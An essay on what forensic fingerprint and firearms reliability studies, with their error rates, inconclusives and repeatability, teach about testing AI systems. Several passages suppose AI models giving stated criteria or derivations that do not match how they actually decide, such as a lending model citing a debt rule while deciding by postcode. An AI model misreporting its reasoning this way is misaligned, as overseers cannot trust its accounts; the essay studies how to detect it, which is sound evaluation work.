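# What forensic examiner reliability studies teach about testing AI systems that state their own criteria

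## Stated criteria in forensic examination and in AI systems

Forensic examiners who work with marks and impressions decide whether two traces have the same source. A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, which someone left at a scene, with an exemplar, which police took from a known person. A firearms examiner uses a microscope to compare the scratches and dents that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. When examiners in either field declare a match, they usually explain it by saying that the agreement between the marks was "sufficient". That explanation is a stated criterion, meaning the rule, threshold or reason that someone gives for a decision. It isn't very informative, because a juror who hears it doesn't learn how much agreement the examiner requires.

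The push to test examiners systematically in the United States came after the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American from Oregon, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings and arrested him in May 2004. Two years later, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee recommended black-box studies, which compare examiners' conclusions with known answers without considering how the examiners reached them. Researchers later added white-box studies, which also record the features and reasons behind each conclusion.

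AI systems now state their criteria too. A language model that grades an essay or screens a loan application can output both a decision and a fluent account of the rule behind it. Forensic researchers have already had to work out how to study whether such accounts are worth anything when people give them.

### One fingerprint comparison

The standard procedure is called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, had 170 practising examiners mark up prints on a screen. Nine of them received a real pair of prints that shows how the procedure works.

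During analysis, the examiner sees only the latent print. She considers what surface it came from, how hard the finger pressed, whether the skin slid, and how clear the ridges are. She marks the minutiae, which are the points where ridges end or fork. Then she decides whether the print holds enough information to be worth comparing. Five of the nine examiners decided it did not and ended their examination there.

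During comparison, she places the exemplar beside the latent and works from coarse to fine detail, starting with the overall flow of the ridges, then the minutiae and the number of ridges between them, then pores and ridge edges if the print is clear enough to show them. She has to allow for distortion, because no two impressions of one finger look the same. At this stage, one of the four remaining examiners decided that the latent was of no value after all.

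In the evaluation step, the examiner decides whether the similarities and differences are enough to support a conclusion. Of the three remaining examiners, one called the comparison inconclusive and two made an identification. One of those two had marked eight corresponding minutiae and two debatable ones, and rated the comparison very difficult.

The prints did come from the same finger. So two examiners were right, and none of the other seven made an error in the usual sense, since nobody excluded the finger. Still, nine professionals looked at the same images and gave three different answers. (Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs near the borderline, so ordinary casework should produce less disagreement than this.)

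Their study left out verification, in which a second examiner reviews the work. Many agencies verify only identifications, and the verifier often knows the first examiner's conclusion, though some laboratories hide it.

Examiners therefore judge sufficiency twice, first when deciding whether to compare the prints and again when deciding what to conclude. The second judgment matters most in court, and ACE-V gives no rule for it. *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a 2017 review by Thompson, Black and colleagues for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, found no formal standard for how similar two prints must be and no numerical threshold for any conclusion. Examiners give more weight to features they think are rare, and they judge rarity from experience rather than data.

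The profession has tried to describe this weighing more exactly. In the ballot draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Technical Report on the Articulation of the Reasoning and Foundational Principles* (2025), the examiner weighs two probabilities against each other, which amounts to a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(what she observed, if the source is the same) ÷ P(what she observed, if the sources differ)

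The draft lets examiners take these probabilities from a validated statistical model or assign them by professional judgment. An identification requires a ratio above some cut-off. In traditional practice, examiners calculate neither the ratio nor the cut-off.

### Counting points or judging the whole

One remedy is a point standard, which requires examiners to find a minimum number of corresponding minutiae before making an identification. In a 2011 INTERPOL survey of 73 countries, cited by Ulery and colleagues, 44 used a point standard and 24 of those required at least 12 minutiae. The United Kingdom and most American agencies once had such rules but replaced them with a holistic approach, in which the examiner weighs the quantity, clarity and rarity of the features together. The International Association for Identification, the profession's main body, resolved in 1973 that there was no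 basis for requiring a fixed minimum.

The case against counting minutiae is fairly strong. Eight clear minutiae in an unusual arrangement may be better evidence than twelve smudged ones in a common arrangement. The count is also partly the examiner's interpretation, because the field has no consistent definition of a minutia. The case for counting is that another person can check a count in a way they can't check a holistic judgment. If a report lists eleven points under a 12-point rule, a defence lawyer can see that something went wrong.

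An American working group, SWGFAST, tried something in between. Forensic Resources, a website for attorneys, describes the group's graph, which plots the quantity of minutiae against their quality. An identification is not warranted below a solid curve, may be warranted in a middle zone where the comparison counts as complex, and is warranted beyond a dotted curve. The group's members drew the curves from their collective experience, not from a study, and examiners can move a print on the graph to account for how rare its features are, so the graph is less of a proper threshold than it looks.

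More recent standards have improved the vocabulary for conclusions more than the threshold for reaching them. The ballot draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2023) split the old "inconclusive" category into three, leaving five conclusions. It defined an identification as "substantially stronger support" for a common source than for different sources, but did not specify how much stronger. The final standard (AAFS Standards Board, 2025) excluded from its scope how a laboratory defines or validates the criteria for choosing a conclusion.

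### "Sufficient agreement" in firearms work

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the professional body for firearms examiners, first formalised their written criterion in 1985. The current wording allows an opinion of common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement", which exists when the likelihood that another tool made the mark is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility".

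PCAST, the council of scientists that advised President Obama, called this criterion circular in 2016. The examiner may declare a match when the agreement is sufficient, and the agreement is sufficient when the examiner is convinced that a different gun could not have made the mark. In its reply, the FBI Laboratory defined practical impossibility as the certainty an examiner has once the agreement is sufficient, which is also circular.

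One clause of the criterion requires the agreement to exceed the best agreement ever demonstrated between marks from different tools. That clause isn't circular, and it sets a real benchmark, at least in principle.

 

FIU's *Sufficient Agreement and Best Known Nonmatch*, a course for trainee examiners, defines the benchmark as the best nonmatch known to each individual examiner. Two examiners who trained on different collections can therefore apply different thresholds while stating the same criterion.

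AFTE defended its wording in reply to a Maryland court that had criticised the field, suggesting that readers take "likelihood" to mean "opportunity" and not a statistical quantity. That answers the complaint that nobody has calculated the likelihood, but it makes the claim harder to test. In the fingerprint profession, by contrast, the 2023 draft from the AAFS Standards Board forbids examiners to support a conclusion with the phrase "practical impossibility".

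None of this shows that firearms examiners get the answer wrong, since people can be very good at recognising things by criteria they can't put into words. PCAST concluded that the field needed empirical tests of performance because no definition could replace them.

### Three forms of stated criterion in AI

An AI system can state a criterion in at least three ways, and the invented examples here show why one test is not enough for all of them.

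An AI system's stated criterion can describe a general policy. For example, a bank might ask its lending model how it treats applicants, and the model might output that it declines anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. Like the AFTE theory, this statement covers all cases rather than a particular one. Testing whether the model follows it requires checking many decisions.

An AI system can give a reason for a single decision. For example, a hospital's triage system might send a patient to the emergency room and state that the deciding factor was chest pain spreading to the left arm. The nearest forensic equivalent is an examiner's markings on a single pair of prints. A tester would want to know whether the triage system would make the same decision for an otherwise identical patient without the arm pain.

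An AI system can also report that it applied a written rubric. For example, a teacher supplies a marking scheme that allots four points for evidence, and the model awards three and cites the scheme. Like a 12-point fingerprint standard, the rubric comes from outside the model, so anyone can read it and compare it with the score. But a score in the rubric's format doesn't establish that the model used the rubric to reach it.

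### Four questions

Any of these systems, and any examiner, raises four separate questions:

- Is the decision right?
- Does the same case get the same decision again?
- Does the stated criterion predict the decision?
- Did the criterion cause the decision?

Suppose the lending model's decisions depend on postcode, and applicants with heavy debts mostly live in a few postcodes. The model may give the same application the same decision every time, and its stated 40% rule will predict most of its decisions because debt and postcode are correlated. But the rule causes none of those decisions, which a tester can discover by changing the postcode while holding the debt fixed. Whether the decisions are right is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the bank never learns which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

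A human examiner's stated criterion can also predict her conclusion perfectly without having led to it. If she works under a 12-point rule and is already convinced that two prints match, she has a motive to find the twelfth point.

Faithfulness is how well a system's account of its criteria matches the criteria its decisions reveal. Grounding also requires that the decision process cause the account that describes it. A model might output the 40% rule because its training text included lending manuals. If it also happens to follow the rule, its account is faithful but not grounded, and could stop matching its behaviour after the next round of training.

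### Ability and threshold

Error rates combine how well someone tells cases apart with how much evidence they require before reaching a conclusion. An examiner might look at 100 mated pairs, which share a source, and 100 nonmated pairs, which don't, and sort them all by how strong the agreement looks.

| Apparent agreement | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 70 |
| Moderate | 11 | 20 |
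| Strong | 35 | 9 |
| Very strong | 50 | 1 |

If an examiner makes an identification only when agreement looks very strong, she makes 50 correct identifications and 1 false one. If she also accepts strong agreement, she makes 85 correct and 10 false. She sees equally well in both cases and has only lowered her threshold. A more able colleague might make 85 correct and 1 false, a result the first examiner can't reach at any threshold.

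Psychologists often measure ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of mated pairs identified, F is the share of nonmated pairs identified, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The cautious policy gives a d′ of 0 − (−2.33) = 2.33, and the bolder one gives nearly the same value, 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32. The colleague's d′ is about 3.37.

A low false positive rate alone may reflect either skill or reluctance to commit. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study with a false positive rate of 1%, in which examiners correctly eliminated only 65% of different-source pairs and called 34% inconclusive. The phrase "sufficient agreement" could describe a cautious policy or a bold one. An AI system's stated criterion of flagging only "clear" cases is just as ambiguous until someone measures the threshold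 the system uses.

### Examiners and AI systems as test subjects

Testing examiners is slow. Ulery and colleagues expected each participant to spend 8 to 12 hours on 22 pairs of prints. Thompson and colleagues recount a study of whether examiners repeat their decisions, in which researchers waited seven months and then showed 72 examiners prints they had seen before, without telling them so. A tester can run an AI system on the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, and each run starts with no memory of the others if the product stores nothing from earlier sessions.

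Those thousand runs all come from one system, so they measure its consistency precisely but are little help in predicting how a different model would decide. A second copy of the same model, used to verify a decision, will also tend to share the first one's mistakes, whereas a second human examiner brings different training and perception.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also record its activity while it makes a decision, and alter that activity to see whether the decision changes. No one can do this with a fingerprint examiner. Outside testers often can't do it with an AI system either, because they only have access through the developer's interface.

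Examiners change gradually over years of training and casework, so last year's test results are still some guide to this year's performance. But a developer can replace an AI system overnight and keep the product name. The old results then apply to a system that no longer makes the decisions, even though the new one may state exactly the same criteria.

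## Accuracy tests with known answers

Researchers running a black-box study need pairs whose true source they know, so they collect prints from known fingers or fire the guns themselves. PCAST argued in 2016 that only this kind of study can validate a method that depends on judgment.

### Why PCAST would accept nothing else

PCAST divided methods into objective and subjective ones. An objective method defines each step in enough quantitative detail that a machine, or a person using almost no judgment, could follow it. A tester can validate the steps separately, for example by measuring how often two different sources happen to fall within the matching rule's tolerance. In a subjective method, such as holistic fingerprint comparison, the examiner carries out those steps mentally, so a tester can only check whether the conclusions are right.

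Casework can't be used to measure examiners' error rates, because nobody has an independent record of the true source. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, reasoning that the FBI had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. PCAST pointed out that this assumes every mistake is discovered.

Many forensic organisations thought PCAST had gone too far. They argued that experience, training, accreditation and research on how much marks vary could also establish validity. PCAST (2017) answered in an addendum that none of them had identified anything other than testing that could do so. A committee of fingerprint specialists raised the better objection that black-box studies might use up the money for research into making the method objective. PCAST largely agreed for fingerprints, where large accuracy tests already existed,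 but not for fields that still lacked them.

A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its calculations are completely specified, so in one sense it is fully objective. But nobody can simply read a decision rule off its billions of numerical weights. Someone testing a loan or triage model therefore faces roughly the same problem PCAST faced with examiners, and has to give the model cases with known answers and check its responses.

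The test also has to include items that match nothing. In a closed-set test, every questioned bullet comes from one of the guns supplied, so an examiner can pick the closest match without having to decide whether it is close enough. PCAST found that closed-set studies had understated false positives and inconclusives by more than 100-fold. A multiple-choice exam for an AI system has the same weakness if the right option is always on the list.

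### Two fingerprint studies

The FBI and the research organisation Noblis ran the study that later ones copied. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each from a pool of 520 mated and 224 nonmated pairs. To make the nonmated pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for exemplars that resembled the latents. Their software showed the latent first, following the order of ACE-V. Examiners had several weeks to finish and couldn't return to earlier pairs.

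The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, a rate of 0.1%. Five examiners were responsible, and no two of them made the same mistake, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught each one. False negatives were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs. About 85% of the examiners made at least one, although 65% said in a survey that they didn't know of any wrong exclusion they had made since their training. A wrongly excluded person usually drops out of the investigation and the examiner never hears about the mistake, so those answers weren't necessarily dishonest or vain.

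Examiners also differed greatly in how often they reached definite conclusions. On mated pairs, the share of decisions that were definite ranged from 15% to 64% across examiners. One examiner made no false negatives but was of little use for exclusions, correctly excluding only 5% of the nonmated pairs.

The FBI had a new database by the time of the successor study, and a larger database can turn up nonmated prints that look much more alike. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025), Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 80 nonmated and 20 mated, without telling them the proportions. False positives made up 0.2% of responses on nonmated pairs, and most came from one participant. The researchers found no evidence that the new database had raised the false positive rate.

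The false negative rate was 7.5% in the 2011 study and 4.2% in the 2025 study, but most of the difference comes from a change of denominator. The 2011 figure leaves out latents that the examiner had judged unsuitable for an identification, whereas the 2025 figure is a share of all responses on mated pairs. The 2011 rate was 5.3% when calculated the same way as the 2025 rate.

### Three firearms studies

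The FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory worked together on the largest firearms study, in which 173 volunteer examiners made 20,130 comparisons (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021). Of these, 8,640 measured accuracy, and the rest tested whether examiners repeated their own and each other's decisions. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) covers the accuracy round.

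The study's designers meant the test to be hard. Most of the guns had parts that the manufacturer had made one after another, which tends to give them similar marks. The ammunition was steel, which takes marks less readily than brass. Each set contained one questioned item and two reference items, all from guns of the same make and model. About a third of the sets were true matches.

On nonmated sets, examiners made 20 false positives with bullets and 26 with cartridge cases, out of roughly 2,800 conclusions each. But they excluded (or "eliminated", as firearms examiners say) only 34% of the nonmated bullets and 49% of the nonmated cartridge cases. Nearly all the other answers were inconclusive. About 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, and 13 examiners made almost half of all the errors in the study.

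In 2023, Guyll and colleagues gave 228 examiners a total of 1,811 comparisons, mostly eight each, of cartridge cases fired by guns that had been in circulation. They used two models of pistol, a HiPoint that leaves many parallel lines on a cartridge case and a Beretta that leaves fewer marks. The examiners made five false positives and one false negative. They identified 99% of the pairs fired by the same HiPoint and 87% of the pairs fired by the same Beretta.

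Noblis and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran a bullet study with 49 examiners and 3,156 comparisons. The study included damaged bullets, as casework does, and bullets from a Glock with polygonal rifling, for which examiners gave inconclusive answers far more often. NIST and Noblis then convened examiners and researchers as the Bullet Black Box Working Group to interpret the results. The group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) warned strongly against quoting any single overall error rate from the study. All the false positives involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves. Nearly all the false negatives came from comparing two types of ammunition fired from the same gun. The same examiners would have had a higher overall error rate if the study had included more pairs of that kind.

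The other four studies do have overall rates:

| Study | Examiners | False positives | False negatives | Nonmated pairs correctly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, fingerprints | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 88% |
| *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 70% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 173 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 34% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 173 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 49% |
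| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 228 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 64% |

The items and denominators differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking. People who quote these studies tend to omit the last column, which varies much more than the false positive rate does.

### How to count an inconclusive

Recent firearms studies typically report error rates below 1%. Critics say those rates don't properly account for inconclusives, a dispute that Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, take up. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a study by Chapnick, Weller and colleagues, *Results of the 3D Virtual Comparison Microscopy Error Rate (VCMER) Study* (2021), whose participants compared 3D scans of fired ammunition on a screen. The 76 examiners among them produced these counts:

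| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mated | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
| Nonmated | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

The error rate on nonmated pairs could be any of the following:

- 3 ÷ 693 = 0.4%, if inconclusives count as correct
- 3 ÷ (3 + 436) = 0.7%, if the researchers drop them
- (3 + 254) ÷ 693 = 37%, if they count as errors

Monson and colleagues defend the first calculation, though they would say that an inconclusive is neither correct nor an error. It makes no claim about the source, so it can't be false, and a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks for anyone to decide. They also think inconclusives help prevent bad identifications, because an examiner forced to choose would sometimes have to guess. These are good reasons to let examiners call difficult pairs inconclusive, but weaker reasons to use the calculation. Under it, every inconclusive lowers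 the reported error rate as much as a correct exclusion would, so an examiner who called everything inconclusive would have an error rate of zero.

PCAST wanted to drop inconclusives because the evidence against a defendant is normally a definite conclusion. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusives and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Counting the inconclusives gives an error rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. The difference is smaller in real data but can still matter. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) showed that dropping inconclusives raised the false positive rate in a handwriting study from 3.1% to 3.6%. For the FBI/Ames bullets, dropping them raises the rate from 0.7% to 2.0%, or 20 errors in 981 definite answers.

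Guyll and colleagues point out that leaving out inconclusives can give very different techniques the same score. If one technique identifies all of 100 mated pairs, and another identifies one and returns 99 inconclusives, both get a perfect score.

Some researchers therefore count inconclusives on known pairs as failures of the procedure, without blaming the individual examiner. A comparison is meant to show whether two marks share a source, and on 254 nonmated pairs it didn't. An exclusion would have helped to clear an innocent suspect. Counting inconclusives as errors also removes an easy way to do well on a test. Undark (2026) quotes a 2025 paper's remark that examiners "can avoid risking an error on a test item by calling inconclusive". *A call for open science in forensics* similarly complains that in the FBI/Ames study, where well over 40% of answers were inconclusive, the measured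 accuracy depended directly on how sure each examiner had to be before giving a definite answer.

Still, the 37% figure gives a missed exclusion the same weight as wrongly linking someone to a gun they never fired. It also depends heavily on the condition of the items, so researchers could raise it by choosing bullets in worse condition, even if the examiners handled them sensibly.

One proposed compromise is to ask a panel of experts whether a pair had enough information for a conclusion, and to count an inconclusive answer as wrong only if the panel says it did. But panels make mistakes too. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus for exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

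The least bad practice is to publish the full table, as Guyll and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. A juror who has just heard an identification wants to know how often identifications are wrong, and none of the three rates measures this. In the Chapnick data, 3 of 456 identifications were wrong, or 0.7%, but that figure depends on 41% of the test pairs being mated. If only 1 pair in 100 were mated, 10,000 pairs would produce about 92 correct identifications and 43 false ones, so nearly a third of identifications would be wrong. Ulery and colleagues note that mated pairs are much more common when police already have a suspect from other evidence than when a database search supplies the candidates.

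Inconclusive results can also be evidence that the sources were different. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners called 36% of nonmated pairs inconclusive but only 6.5% of mated pairs. An inconclusive therefore multiplied the odds of different sources by about 5.6, and for the HiPoint by about 56. One explanation is that some examiners are reluctant to exclude at all. In the NIST-Noblis study, 18 of the 49 examiners never excluded bullets from two guns of the same make and model, although their laboratories allowed it. A jury that takes "inconclusive" to mean "could go either way" may be ignoring evidence for the defence.

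### When an AI system declines to answer

AI benchmarks have tended to err in the opposite direction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of them correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The three ways of counting inconclusives work here too:

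| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions together | 76% | 78% |

The newer model is clearly better on the first two measures but slightly worse on the third, accuracy, so a benchmark that publishes only accuracy would rank it below the older model.

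Kalai and colleagues suggested telling the model in advance the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Forensic studies could use the same scoring rule, which would at least show whether examiners can move their thresholds on request. Most of these studies don't penalise examiners for inconclusives, while most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised score an abstention the same as a mistake. Examiners and developers very likely respond to these incentives.

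### What a clean record can show

Chapnick's examiners made no false negatives in 491 comparisons of mated pairs. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

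For 491 comparisons, the bound is about 0.6%. According to PCAST, the true error rate could be as high as 3% after 100 tests without an error, and as high as 26% after 10. (The shortcut gives 30% for 10 tests because it is accurate only when p is small.) Claiming an error rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without an error.

Treating the 491 comparisons as independent is a big assumption, because they involved only 17 different mated pairs, which many examiners saw. If errors depended entirely on the pair, the study would amount to 17 trials, and the bound would be 16%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between 16% and the one that assumes independence.

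Comparisons that share an examiner or a gun are not independent, and confidence intervals that ignore this are too narrow. This is one of the main complaints in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024). Monson and colleagues used a model that gives each examiner a separate error probability, and it puts the false positive rate for bullets between 0.3% and 1.4%. They acknowledge that the model doesn't allow for differences between guns.

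Testing an AI system by running it many times can mislead in the same way. A thousand correct runs on one loan application are good evidence about that application and almost none about the next. The number of different cases matters more, and it is often small. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49, an extraordinary result. By the same 5% standard, though, one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, even if the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations.

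### Who took the tests, and on what

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and concluded that all had flaws serious enough to invalidate them. None of the research teams had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners they needed. The reviewers also objected to how the teams treated inconclusive answers, chose participants and items, and handled missing answers.

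The participants are mostly volunteers, and people who volunteer for a demanding test may be better examiners than those who don't. Cuellar and colleagues cite an analysis by Khan and Carriquiry, who found that the FBI/Ames volunteers were not representative of examiners and that this might have lowered the error rates. Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better. They also argue that any extra care volunteers took would be offset by the absence of normal safeguards, such as review by a second examiner. They may be right, but they assume the two effects cancel out without measuring either.

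Examiners who withdrew from the study early made no false positives with bullets, while those who stayed made ten, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). If anything, this goes against the critics. But there were too few errors to detect a moderate difference, and the comparison leaves out people who never took part. Of the 256 examiners who first expressed interest, 173 became active participants.

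Ulery and colleagues wrote that a representative sample was not feasible because no list of all American fingerprint examiners exists. Most of their participants were volunteers, but employers had encouraged or required some to take part.

Missing answers are a problem if examiners tend to leave out the pairs they would have got wrong. In the 2025 fingerprint study, 156 examiners with 100 pairs each should have produced 15,600 responses, but the researchers received 14,224. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that examiners could not skip or reorder pairs, so the gaps probably come mainly from people who stopped partway rather than people who avoided hard pairs. The gaps also probably have little effect on the false positive rate, which would only have risen from 0.2% to about 0.3% even if the missing answers on nonmated pairs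 had contained errors at five times the observed rate. Missing answers could change the error rate more in studies with more dropouts.

Researchers usually defend their choice of test items by saying that they chose hard ones, so error rates in casework should be lower. Monson and colleagues suggest that their rates may be an upper bound. That seems reasonable for undamaged items from similar guns, but less convincing for crushed bullet fragments, which they didn't test. Cuellar and colleagues want researchers first to establish what guns and ammunition turn up in crimes and then to sample from that range. This would be slow and expensive, but it would settle the question better than arguing about which items are harder.

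PCAST also asked that people with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the studies. FBI staff helped run both the 2011 fingerprint study and the FBI/Ames study. The FBI/Ames study excluded FBI examiners and separated the staff who dealt with participants from those who knew the answers. PCAST cited the 2011 study as an excellent example, so it evidently didn't consider the FBI's involvement disqualifying.

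Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. They are right if they mean that nobody has an error rate that a court could apply to the particular examiner in front of it. But the studies still tell us about examiners' ability. The FBI/Ames examiners correctly identified 77% of mated bullet sets and wrongly identified 0.7% of nonmated ones, a d′ of about 3.2, on items chosen to be confusing. The use of volunteers can't explain performance like that, though it could well explain an error rate of 0.7% rather than 2%.

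Although AI systems don't volunteer for tests or get tired halfway through, as human examiners can, their developers can choose which results to publish. Evaluators also have to decide how to score missing answers from runs that crash or time out.

### When the answer key is wrong

Forensic researchers have a great advantage over most people who test AI because they made the marks and so know the truth independently of anyone's opinion. Their mistakes tend to be clerical. In the 2025 fingerprint study, for example, a file-naming error put one latent into two nonmated pairs instead of one mated and one nonmated, which left 149 mated and 151 nonmated pairs instead of 150 of each.

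People usually produce an AI benchmark's answer key by solving the problems themselves. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that those answers were right and the human solutions were wrong. The model scored 49 out of 50, and leaving those errors in the key would have lowered that score substantially.

Errors in the answer key become a bigger problem as systems improve. If 4% of a key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of about 4%, and a tester could spend a long time looking for faults in the system. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong helps but introduces a bias, because it misses cases where the system and the key made the same mistake. A fairer check would also recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

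For many decisions that people want AI systems to make, such as grading an essay, no physical evidence like a bullet or a finger can establish the right answer. The answer key is a consensus of experts, and the palm-print study shows that such a key can fail badly when one expert disagrees with the rest.

### One rate for many kinds of case

The Bullet Black Box Working Group's warning about overall rates applies to every study in this field, because an overall rate depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers happened to include. Guyll and colleagues used about equal numbers of HiPoint and Beretta pairs and found that examiners identified 93% of mated pairs overall. A laboratory with Berettas in nine-tenths of its cases would expect the same examiners to identify about 89%.

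The average also combines examiners with different error rates. Two examiners made more than half of the false positives in the NIST-Noblis study. Without them, the false positive rate falls by more than half, and a study that recruited two more like them would report a much higher rate. Because a single percentage would be misleading, the working group asks anyone who cites its figures to specify the gun, the ammunition, the condition of the bullets and the denominator, and to note that rates vary by examiner.

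AI systems can be even more uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A manager who relied on the 46% figure would trust the agents too little to monitor training runs and too much to write serving code.

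There is some reason to expect human examiners' skill to carry over from one task to another, because examiners share training and a visual system. People's intuitions about which tasks are similar are a less reliable guide to where an AI system will fail. Testing a triage model on chest pain therefore gives some evidence of how well it handles chest pain, but a hospital that wants to use it for head injuries needs to test it on head injuries.

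### What a right answer leaves open

These error rates don't measure whether examiners follow the criterion they state. Monson and colleagues gave all 173 examiners the same AFTE definitions, and the false positive rate for bullets was 0.7%. The examiners could have produced that rate by applying the definitions carefully, going by overall impression, or responding to some feature that none of them could name.

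An AI system's accuracy also doesn't show whether it reached its answers by the method it states. Chandra and colleagues' figure of 49 out of 50 counts final answers, so a model could print a derivation, reach the right result some other way, and get the same score.

The Bullet Black Box Working Group went back to the comparisons with the highest error rates to find out what had gone wrong. Sometimes its members could see a likely cause, such as two different types of ammunition. In many cases they couldn't work out how the examiner had reached the decision, because the study hadn't required examiners to write down their reasons.

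## Tests of whether the same case gets the same decision

An examiner who applies a fixed standard should reach the same conclusion each time she sees the same pair of prints. Researchers can test this even when she records no reasons, and even on borderline pairs where nobody can say whether "inconclusive" was right. They measure repeatability, which is how often one examiner repeats a decision, and reproducibility, which is how often different examiners agree.

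### Fingerprint examiners, seven months later

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes a retest of 72 examiners seven months after they took part in the same researchers' 2011 accuracy study. Each examiner received 25 pairs that they had already judged, 16 mated and 9 nonmated, without knowing that the pairs were repeats. The researchers chose most of the pairs at random but included ones that the examiner had got wrong, to see whether errors recur.

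Examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changed decisions became inconclusive, though some reversed completely. Of 265 correct identifications in the random sample of mated pairs, examiners repeated 236, reached no conclusion on 20, and changed 9 to wrong exclusions.

The changes were concentrated on pairs that examiners had disagreed about in the first test. On 257 of the 389 mated pairs in that sample, every examiner in the first test had agreed about whether to make an identification. At least one examiner changed that decision on 2 of those 257 pairs, and on 44 of the other 132. The examiners could also tell, to some extent, which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of identifications that they had rated as obvious, easy or of medium difficulty, and 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

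Ulery and colleagues think most of the inconsistency comes from forcing a continuous judgment into a few categories. If the agreement between two prints is close to an examiner's threshold, the pair can fall on either side of it on different days. She might see different features the second time, or she might see the same features and apply a stricter standard. The retest couldn't distinguish these explanations because it recorded only conclusions.

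Slow changes in the examiners explain little of their inconsistency. When they judged whether a latent print was good enough to support an identification, they made the same decision again 92.2% of the time after a gap of days and 89.7% after seven months.

When researchers retested four false positives, examiners repeated none of them. That is encouraging, but with only four trials, the true recurrence rate could be as high as 53% by the 5% standard used for clean records. The evidence on false negatives is firmer. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 wrong exclusions (30%), so rechecking their own work months later would have caught about 70%. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner who didn't know the first conclusion would have caught 81%.

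The retest also produced new wrong exclusions, and the overall false negative rate did not improve significantly. A second examination therefore helps only if the laboratory investigates disagreements, because simply replacing the first answer with the second would correct some mistakes and introduce others.

### Firearms examiners, by post

The FBI/Ames study sent examiners bullets and cartridge cases in six mailings over two years. Examiners returned each packet with their conclusions. The researchers later mailed some packets again, either to a different examiner or to the same one with at least one other mailing in between. Many participants had dropped out by then, but 105 stayed long enough for the researchers to measure whether they repeated their decisions.

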